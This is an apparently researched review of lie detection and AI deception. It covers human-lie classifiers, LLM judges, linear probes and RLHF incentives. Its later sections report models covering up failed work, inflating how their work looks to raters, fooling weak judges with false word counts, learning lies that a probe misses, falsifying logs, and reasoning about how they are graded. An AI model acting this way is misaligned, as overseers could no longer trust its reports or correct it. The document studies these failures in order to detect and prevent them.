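
In the game Diplomacy, a program that compared offers with each player's interests wrongly flagged far fewer honest messages than human players did. An organisation might give its evaluators a program to help them spot deception. This could be a classifier trained on the wording of human lies and truths, a general language model asked for a verdict, or a probe, which searches a model's internal activations for a pattern that accompanies false statements.

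Classifiers and language models use text the evaluator can already read, so they help only if they judge it better than a person does. A probe uses information the evaluator doesn't have.

### Classifiers trained on human lies

Classifiers judge human statements better than people do. Loconte and colleagues' meta-analysis of automated lie detection combined the results of 3,653 classifiers tested on 97 datasets. Average accuracy was 74.4% for equal numbers of lies and truths, with a 95% confidence interval from 71.2% to 77.4%. For a judge that favors neither answer, that is a d′ of about 1.3, compared with about 0.2 for the average person.

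The suggested ceiling of 70% to 75% is based on the similar results of careful human coding and demanding interviews. An average alone cannot establish a ceiling, since some classifiers score well above the average. Newer techniques have barely raised accuracy, which is better evidence for a ceiling. The table shows how predicted accuracy changes with several study features, each adjusted for the others.

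| Feature | Compared with | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers | Word categories and similar counts | +1.5 |
| Smaller language models such as BERT, usually trained further on labelled lies | Simple statistical models | +3.5 |
| Large language models | Simple statistical models | −1.2 |
| Test on a separate dataset | Test within the same dataset | −4.7 |
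| Instructed lies that nobody can verify | Fully verifiable statements | +5.7 |
| Online experiment | Offline experiment | +18.5 |

The large language models were tested in just 12 reports, and most of the models were only prompted for a verdict. They might do better if trained on labelled lies.

The largest difference in the table comes from the source of the statements, perhaps because online experiments supply more training examples. The quality of the labels is a more serious problem. Only 12.46% of the reports used statements that the researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. In another 38%, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth but could not check what those people wrote. In 26%, researchers inferred which statements were lies, for example from a court's decision or readers' impressions. A classifier trained on readers' impressions learns to recognize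 what people find suspicious, which is a poor guide to whether a statement is a lie.

When 90% of the statements were of the same kind, the classifiers' predicted accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% they would have reached by always choosing the more common kind. The meta-analysis excluded lies told by language models, and its 74.4% accuracy estimate is probably too high for those. In Pfründer and colleagues' experiment, a classifier of similar accuracy failed to detect most of the invented stories that Llama rewrote.

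### Language models as judges

A language model asked whether a statement is a lie performs much like a person. Markowitz and Levine gave 700 statements to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The statements were hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. Each model judged every statement twice under each of seven theories of deception, once with only a summary of the theory and once with relevant passages from its main publications as well. This produced 39,200 judgments.

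The models judged 54.6% of the statements correctly and called 58.3% of them true. With equal numbers of lies and truths, that implies they caught about 46% of the lies and called about 37% of the truths lies, almost the same as the 47% and 39% for people in the 2006 meta-analysis. Accuracy was 54.5% with the extra passages and 54.6% without them.

The choice of theory changed the models' bias far more than their accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 50.9% under interpersonal deception theory, which emphasises how liar and listener respond to each other, to 58.8% under an approach that looks for details and complications. The share of statements the models called true ranged from 32.2% under the verifiability approach to 88.1% under truth-default theory. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements that revealed little, but did not help them tell lies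 from truths.

However, accuracy may understate the effect of truth-default theory. When half of the statements are lies, a judge who labels only 12% of statements as lies can be right at most 62% of the time. The models' accuracy under this theory was not significantly different from the best result of 58.8%, so most of the statements they labeled as lies must have been lies. They would still have missed about four fifths of all the lies.

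The results also depended on which statements were judged. On one set of cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% across theories. In the 2025 study by Miah and colleagues, models reached nearly 80% accuracy on court testimony. But the labels came from the courts' decisions, so a model could score well by matching decisions that were wrong.

Earlier models were much more biased towards judging statements true. Markowitz and Hancock reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard judged almost every statement true, even when the prompt encouraged suspicion. Telling them how many of the statements were lies did not remove the bias. In a 2025 study by Markowitz and Levine, Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to answer "true" for opinions about friends and "lie" for interviews about cheating. An organisation that uses a language model as a judge should therefore measure the model's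 bias with the exact prompt and kind of output it will judge.

### People who can overrule a classifier

A program that detects lies better than people do may stop being useful once a person makes the final decision. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, collected 1,640 answers about people's plans for the coming week. Truth-tellers described their own plans, while liars described someone else's as if they were their own. A classifier that counted words by category was 69% accurate on answers not used in its training.

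The researchers then asked 586 people to rate 325 of those answers on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). For some people, the slider started near the middle of the scale. For others, it started at the classifier's score, and some of them could move it freely while the rest could move it by no more than 10 points. The table gives the results after averaging about three people's ratings of each answer.

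| | Lies caught | Truths believed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 24% | 78% | 50% |
| Classifier alone | 76% | 60% | 69% |
| People free to overrule the classifier | 25% | 76% | 51% |
| People limited to 10 points | 60% | 74% | 67% |

People who could overrule the classifier did no better than people who never saw its score. Both groups agreed with it on about 47% of the answers, which suggests that those who saw the score largely ignored it. The limited adjustments increased the share of answers judged truthful but barely changed d′, which was 0.96 for the classifier and 0.90 after the adjustments.

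Kleinberg and Verschuere hoped that people would help most when the classifier was unsure. When the classifier scored an answer between 40 and 60, it was right 62% of the time, while people who could overrule it were right 55% of the time. The instructions seem not to have included the classifier's accuracy, so people had little reason to trust it over their own impression.

### Who asks for a machine's verdict

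People can also choose whether to consult a program. For *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,536 true and false statements about weekend plans. It was 67% accurate but biased towards labelling statements as lies, which it did for 81% of the false statements and 47% of the true ones.

The researchers then told 2,040 people that half of the statements were lies and had each person judge one. A correct judgment earned £0.50, and an accusation could cost the statement's writer a bonus. The four groups had 510 people each. One group had no classifier, and another saw the classifier's verdict automatically. People in the other two groups could pay £0.05 to request the verdict, but in one of these groups the researchers always withheld it and refunded the money.

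| | Accused the writer | Accusations that were correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 19.2% | 40.8% | 46.5% |
| Verdict shown to everyone | 30.4% | 60.7% | 56.5% |
| Verdict available on request | 31.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| Verdict requested but withheld | 23.1% | 46.6% | 48.4% |

When everyone was shown the classifier's verdict, they made more accusations, and nearly all of the increase came from correct accusations. False accusations made up about 11% of all judgments without the classifier and 12% with it.

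Only 31% of people asked for the machine's verdict when they had to pay for it. When the verdict was "lie", 85% of those who had asked for it accused the writer, compared with 40% of those who saw it automatically. People who ask might already be more suspicious, so the study included a group that could ask for the verdict but never received it. In that group, those who asked accused the writer 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

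Most people seem to ignore a verdict they did not ask for. If we assume that 31% of the people who saw the verdict automatically would have paid for it, and that they followed it as often as those who did pay, we can calculate how often the rest accused the writer when the verdict was "lie".

(0.402 − 0.314 × 0.849) ÷ 0.686 ≈ 0.20

People who chose not to see the verdict also made accusations 20% of the time. If evaluators behaved the same way, giving them all a classifier would change the decisions of only a minority. That minority would follow the classifier closely, including when it labelled an honest sender a liar.

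### Resistance to confident accusations

People might make better use of a program if they knew how accurate it was. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, including Kleinberg and Verschuere, tested this with a fictitious lie detector in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). They told some participants that the detector was right 54% of the time and others that it was right 89% of the time. The researchers made up its verdicts to match these figures and gave each verdict a level of confidence. The analysis covered 373 people, who each judged ten written accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident.

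People using the 89% detector did worse than the detector alone. Their ratings had an AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 for the detector's own scores. The corresponding d′ values were about 1.0 and 1.8. With the 54% detector, people reached an AUC of 0.57, not significantly different from the detector's 0.54.

The people with the better detector therefore did worse than the detector but much better than people usually do alone. The experiment had no group without a detector, but people with the 54% detector had a d′ of about 0.25, close to the usual human result. An organisation that insists on a human decision should care both whether a program helps its users and whether the users do better than the program alone, since the first can be true without the second.

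On a 100-point scale, people moved "lie" verdicts an average of 19 points towards "true", but moved "true" verdicts only 5 points towards "lie". They also made larger changes to more confident verdicts, but only when the verdict was "lie". The scale could explain some of this, because a verdict near one end leaves room to move in only one direction. But that applies equally to confident "true" verdicts, so it seems likely that people are really reluctant to accept confident accusations.

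The more people thought they could outperform the detector, the further they departed from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34). Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people hesitate to accuse others because accusations have negative social consequences. Evaluators may hesitate less when the sender is a language model, since calling its output deceptive doesn't damage anyone's reputation, except perhaps the developer's. These three experiments didn't test that, because all the senders were people.

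### What a person can add to a machine's verdict

In all three experiments, the program had nearly all the information that people had about each statement. When people disagreed with the program, they were mostly relying on the same weak impressions that produce 54% accuracy elsewhere.

Kleinberg and Verschuere had expected people to contribute knowledge of the world. Their example is a traveller who plans to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which the Underground does not serve. A reader who knows this has good reason to doubt the trip, while a program that counts words would miss the mistake. But every answer in their experiment described a different personal plan, and readers could rarely know enough about it to notice something wrong.

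An evaluator who has the source document or the log of a model's actions is in a better position than one who has only the model's answer. An organisation could let evaluators overrule a lie-detection program when they can point to such evidence, but not merely because an answer sounds honest. These experiments did not test that rule, but it would restrict the kind of overruling that lowered accuracy in Kleinberg and Verschuere's study.

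### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in stages called layers, and each layer produces many activations for every token. To build a probe, a researcher gives the model many true and false statements and records the activations at one layer, often at the marker that ends the model's answer. The researcher then uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights for these activations that best separate the true statements from the false ones.

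score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

x₁ to xₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. The probe is linear because it only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. If the researcher labelled true statements as 1 and false ones as 0, a high score means the activations resemble those for true statements. The researcher can calculate a score for any new answer from the same model.

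The probe relies on the finding that models' activations differ between familiar truths and familiar falsehoods. But it is trained with logistic regression, which uses any difference that separates the two sets of examples. If every false statement in the training data follows an instruction to lie, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction rather than the falsehood. The classifier for fake hotel reviews had a similar problem, because it could have learned to distinguish guests from paid writers.

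### Probes that mistake obedience for honesty

Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes for this problem on their own collection of model answers. The models had either played characters such as a flat-earther or answered correctly as a helpful assistant. The table shows the AUC of some of these probes on Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means a probe tended to rate false answers as more honest than true ones.

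| How the researchers trained the probe | Original instructions | Both answers after the character's instructions | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| True scientific facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-played reasons to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Activations when the model answers "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
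| True and false replies to the same instructions | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Most earlier probes did well with the original instructions. But the false answers always followed a character's instructions and the true ones always followed the neutral instruction, so a probe could succeed by telling the instructions apart. The researchers therefore put both true and false answers after the character's instructions. Some probes still worked, while others did worse than guessing.

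In the obedience test, the correct answer broke an instruction and the wrong answer followed it. In one example, the model was asked for 7 + 6 and told to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, was in round brackets, and the wrong answer, 11, was in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers as more honest, and the exception had given inverted results on other tests.

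Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe with added examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer, so that obedience no longer went together with truth. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, as they acknowledge, because they designed its training to solve that problem. Its AUC of at least 0.90 on the characters' answers, for all three models they tested, is more impressive because those answers were not in its training data.

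Other misleading patterns probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but its AUC was 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions. The experiments used single questions and models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about long conversations or the largest models.

A model playing a flat-earther arguably isn't trying to deceive anyone, so a probe for deception should not flag it. Von Klinski and colleagues reply that users see the same false content whatever the reason for it. That is a good reason to flag the answer if the evaluator wants to catch falsehoods, but not if the evaluator wants to detect intent to deceive. The obedience test is harder to dismiss, because neither aim justifies treating 11 as the more honest answer to 7 + 6.

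### The shortage of reliable examples

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, doubt that anyone can yet properly evaluate detectors of strategic deception by AI systems. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they argue that a proper test needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the necessary examples do not yet exist. They consider several proposed workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

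When a researcher orders a model to lie, the label is fairly reliable, but a probe may detect the order instead of the lie. Examples of a model misleading someone without being told to are more realistic, but someone has to decide whether the model believed otherwise. Luikham used GPT-4.1 Mini to decide this, so the 93% accuracy of those classifiers partly measures their agreement with another model's judgment.

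Wrong labels can make a perfect detector look useless. Suppose an average laboratory judge labels 1,000 outputs, 20 of them deceptive, by reading them. The judge labels 9 of the deceptive outputs and 382 honest ones as deceptive. A perfect probe would flag exactly the 20 deceptive outputs. Measured against the judge's labels, it would seem to have wrongly flagged 11 honest outputs and missed 382 deceptive ones. A probe trained to reproduce the judge's mistakes would score much better.

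Loconte and colleagues point out that psychologists face a similar choice between realistic lies and reliable labels. But psychologists can at least stage an event and know what each participant did. When researchers stage an event for a model, they know what information it received. That is enough to show that a statement is false, but it may not be enough to show that the model was strategically misleading anyone.

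### Giving probe scores to evaluators

Von Klinski and colleagues compared their probes' scores with the labels but did not give the scores to human evaluators, so their results can't show whether a probe would improve anyone's decisions. The experiments with human lies suggest that an accurate score may help much less when people can overrule it.

Evaluators might treat a probe's score differently because it comes from information they cannot read themselves. They might also find it harder to use, because a single score doesn't identify which sentence is false. An evaluator who finds an answer convincing then has nothing specific to check.

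A direct test would give three groups of evaluators outputs with reliable ground truth. One group would see no score, another the probe's score, and the third a random number presented as a score. Like bogus training in the earlier experiments, the random number would show how much of any change came from greater suspicion alone. Researchers should also let some evaluators look up sources, to find out whether a score helps them choose what to check.

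Until such results exist, a developer could use a probe to choose which outputs to check thoroughly, then judge those outputs by the evidence the check finds. The developer should also check a random sample of the outputs that the probe rates as honest. Mostly, only developers and people who run models on their own computers can use a probe this way. This approach also assumes that the developer hasn't trained the model to score well on the probe, which could teach the model to evade it.

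## What missed deception teaches a model trained on human ratings

A model trained to score well on a lie detector may learn to evade it. The same could happen with human evaluators when developers train a model on their ratings. If an evaluator misses a deception, the model gets a good rating for it, and training makes similar answers more likely.

### How ratings become a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a language model's answers. Rating every answer by hand would cost too much, so developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

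Raters' mistakes do limited harm if they depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that such mistakes weaken the training signal by a factor of

J = 1 − share of wrong answers approved − share of right answers rejected

According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the model still learns the right thing if J is positive and the wrong thing if it is negative. The average laboratory judge believes 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so J is 0.08, a very weak signal that still favours honesty. Computer-graded tasks can tolerate a lot of random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on programming tests was 0.89 when 5% of both right and wrong answers were misgraded, and 0.87 when 30% were.

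A sender's manner influences people's mistakes, so they are not random in this way. If raters accept confident falsehoods more often than hesitant ones, the confident ones receive more reward, and training shifts the model towards them. Collecting more ratings would not correct this, and neither would a majority vote.

### When admitting failure pays

Suppose a model has failed to fix a bug. It can admit this and receive an average reward of *a*, or claim that it succeeded. If the evaluator believes the claim, the model receives 1. If the evaluator catches the lie, which happens with probability *h*, the model receives −*k*.

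average reward for covering up = (1 − h) − h × k = 1 − h(1 + k)

Admitting the failure therefore pays better if

h > (1 − a) ÷ (1 + k)

If a is 0.2, evaluators would have to catch more than 80% of cover-ups when there is no penalty (k = 0), but only more than 16% when the penalty is 4. The average laboratory judge catches 47% of lies, so a large penalty looks like an easy substitute for better evaluators.

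But evaluators also penalise honest successes they wrongly doubt. With a false-alarm rate of 39% and a penalty of 4, the average reward for an honest success is 0.61 − 0.39 × 4, or about −0.95. The table compares the average judge with one who is right about 85% of both lies and truths, as the police trainees were when they withheld their evidence.

| Judge | Penalty (k) | Admitted failure | Covered-up failure | Honest success |
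|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average laboratory judge | 0 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Average laboratory judge | 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Average laboratory judge | 4 | 0.20 | −1.35 | −0.95 |
| Judge who is right 85% of the time | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Judge who is right 85% of the time | 1 | 0.20 | −0.70 | 0.70 |
| Judge who is right 85% of the time | 4 | 0.20 | −3.25 | 0.25 |

With the average judge and a penalty of 4, the model would do best to report failure even when it had succeeded. Training rewards both honest success and honest admission only if the threshold (1 − a) ÷ (1 + k) falls between the judge's false-alarm rate and hit rate. For the average judge, that requires a penalty between about 0.70 and 1.05, and even then honest success earns hardly more than admitting failure. For the better judge, any penalty up to about 4.3 would work.

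These hit and false-alarm rates are only illustrative, since they come from people judging other people. The calculation also treats h as fixed, but training could lower it by teaching the model to write more convincing cover-ups.

### Raters who see only part of the work

Failures are easier to hide when evaluators cannot see everything a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this situation mathematically. It assumes that a rater sees some evidence, such as a log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the work based on that belief. Training therefore rewards how good the work looks to the rater.

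In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software and can hide any error messages. Suppose the rater values a failed installation at −5, a failed installation with hidden errors at −6, and an untouched computer at 0. If the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values the empty log at 0.2 × (−6), or −1.2, much better than the −5 for a visible error message. Hiding the errors earns a higher rating unless the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely.

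Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a model earns higher ratings by making raters overestimate its work more. They also describe overjustification, in which a model does worse work to stop raters from underestimating it. For example, if a rater suspects that an empty log means the model did nothing, the model may learn to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. More suspicious raters may therefore get more unnecessary evidence instead of better work.

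Their main theorem compares two models. One earns the highest possible ratings but does not do the best possible work, while the other does the best work but does not earn the highest ratings. If the same events always produce the same evidence, the highly rated model must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that

average rating − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

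If one model has a higher average rating than another but a lower true value, raters must be overestimating its work more, or underestimating it less, than the other model's.

The theorem describes the result of perfect training on unlimited ratings. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice, and it doesn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases, and the correction produced the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the assistant had set errors to be hidden, so the developer couldn't tell from the ratings how much the rater objected to hiding them.

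### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on imperfect rewards makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. It used Llama 2 7B for questions about long reading passages and Deepseek-Coder 7B for programming problems. Both models are small and were already old by 2026.

In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They could see the passage and the model's argument for its answer. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. They were paid more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

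For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's evaluations of similar arguments and another on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training | Rise in percentage points |
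|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The paper's summary gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, both are increases of about 60%.

Wen and colleagues call a wrong answer that evaluators approve a false positive, but in lie detection it counts as a missed deception, not a false alarm. Counted this way, the evaluators' hit rate, or the share of wrong answers they caught, fell from 59% to 35% on the first reading task. With a penalty of 0.5 for being caught and a reward of 0.2 for admitting failure, that fall would be enough to make covering up the better-rewarded choice on average. However, nobody tested whether the models had any indication that their answers were wrong, so many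 of the "deceptions" may have been honest errors.

The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved their answers more often. In the reading task, the trained model was better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. In the programming task, it wrote more complicated programs that passed the evaluators' tests but were wrong. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and still made more mistakes.

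When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models only for being correct, evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less. This supports their explanation that the imperfect rewards taught the models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows what standard training does. They found that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passages, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The language model saw only the beginning of each passage during training. They had GPT-4o check these excerpts, and it judged that about 86% to 88% lacked enough information to answer the question.

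The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both programs the full passages and using the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they took the restored text out again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, which it had done in their repeat of the original experiment. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

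Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training set-ups and did not test human evaluators. They also found that the training cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if faults like this explained most of the programming result.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that cutting long texts is common in training and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long source. This is a reasonable simulation of poor supervision, but their paper had presented the set-up as standard practice. The reading results are best taken as evidence of what can happen when a reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and they are poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads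 people.

A comparison of six models in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) also found no general effect of preference training. It measured how often models faked compliance with harmful requests by giving answers that only sounded harmful. Models with preference training did this slightly less often than models trained only on example answers, but the difference was not significant. With so few models, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

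### Training with a lie detector

If human raters miss too many deceptions, a developer could give them a machine lie detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested whether this makes a model more honest or only better at avoiding detection. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an executive asks an app's AI assistant about problems with its recommendations, and the deceptive answer denies an incident recorded in the app's log.

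The detector was a probe trained on 5% of the examples. The researchers simulated raters who valued an undetected lie at 2, a truthful answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. If the detector catches a fraction h of lies, the average value of a lie is 2 − 3h. If the model could not influence which lies the detector caught, truthful answers would score higher on average whenever the detector caught more than a third of lies.

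In practice, the detector had to be much better than that. The researchers first used GRPO, an algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their relative rewards. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained model deceived in over 85% of its answers. The model lied in 93% of its answers when the detector caught 57% of lies, and in 8% when the detector caught 95%. A model that tries many answers can discover which lies go undetected, so the detector catches a smaller share of the lies the model learns to tell than of ordinary lies.

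DPO, an algorithm that learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, gave the model less opportunity to discover these lies, and deception stayed below 25% with realistic detectors. The strength of the training penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero under GRPO, while a weak one led to about 90% undetected deception.

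Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, limiting the model's exploration, keeping it close to an honest original version, and monitoring it with a separate detector. They also assumed that a reliable rater would review every answer the detector flagged, so honest answers lost no reward through false alarms. A developer who did the same could penalise deception heavily without the drawback shown in the earlier table.

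The experiment used simulated raters, one dataset, and models that had at most 8 billion parameters and had already been trained to be honest. The exact thresholds may not apply to larger models. Still, the results suggest that average human judges would be a poor safeguard against a model that can learn which lies they miss.

### Checkable tasks and rewards for admitting failure

On some tasks, automatic checks such as a program's tests can replace raters' impressions, but these checks also make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that models acting as judges accept some wrong solutions and simple rules reject some correct ones.

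However, imperfect checks do not always make a model more misleading. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. The models kept producing such programs, but no more often as training continued. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to exploit weak tests, perhaps because its reward depended on only the two simplest tests. Close to half of the undeserved reward in the 2026 study went to programs with real bugs, so a developer would still have to improve the tests.

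Developers can also reward a model for admitting failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes giving GPT-5 Thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example because a web browser did not work or an image was missing. During training, the model earned a reward for admitting that it could not complete the task. Because the developers had created the obstacles, they knew that any claim of success was false. In the earlier calculation, this brings h close to 1, and even a small reward then makes admitting failure a better strategy than covering it up.

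OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Thinking deceived in 17% of coding tests, compared with 47% for its predecessor, o3, and in 9% of questions about missing images, compared with 87% for o3. But both tests resembled situations used in GPT-5 Thinking's training. On a broader test of recognising unanswerable questions, it correctly abstained 53% of the time, compared with 44% for o3. The models also differed in other ways, so GPT-5 Thinking's training on impossible tasks may not explain the whole improvement.

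Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 falsified a log in 3.4% of tests when given a mildly worded goal, and in 21% when told that nothing else mattered. In 48% of samples, the model reasoned about how someone would grade its work. A model that recognises a test may behave better there than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card lists deceptive behaviours that the company found in a later model, GPT-5.1 Thinking, including using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources.

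OpenAI goes further with confessions, which it rewards separately for honesty. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why this could work even with a judge that is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 50% chance of tricking the judge into accepting a bad solution. Tricking the judge earns more reward on average. But if a false confession would also fool the judge 50% of the time, an honest one earns more if the judge accepts it more than half the time. An honest confession should be easier to get accepted, because the model can point to exactly what it did wrong.

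In one experiment, a model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and a weaker model that counted badly judged the result. The first model learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the real count was. The judge became worse at detecting bad answers, but the first model's confessions became more accurate, eventually approaching 100%.

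A model may be less likely to admit a fault it hasn't detected. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess to failures caused by confusion than to deliberate misbehavior. They also note that a model may answer the questions in a confession honestly without revealing problems the questions don't cover.
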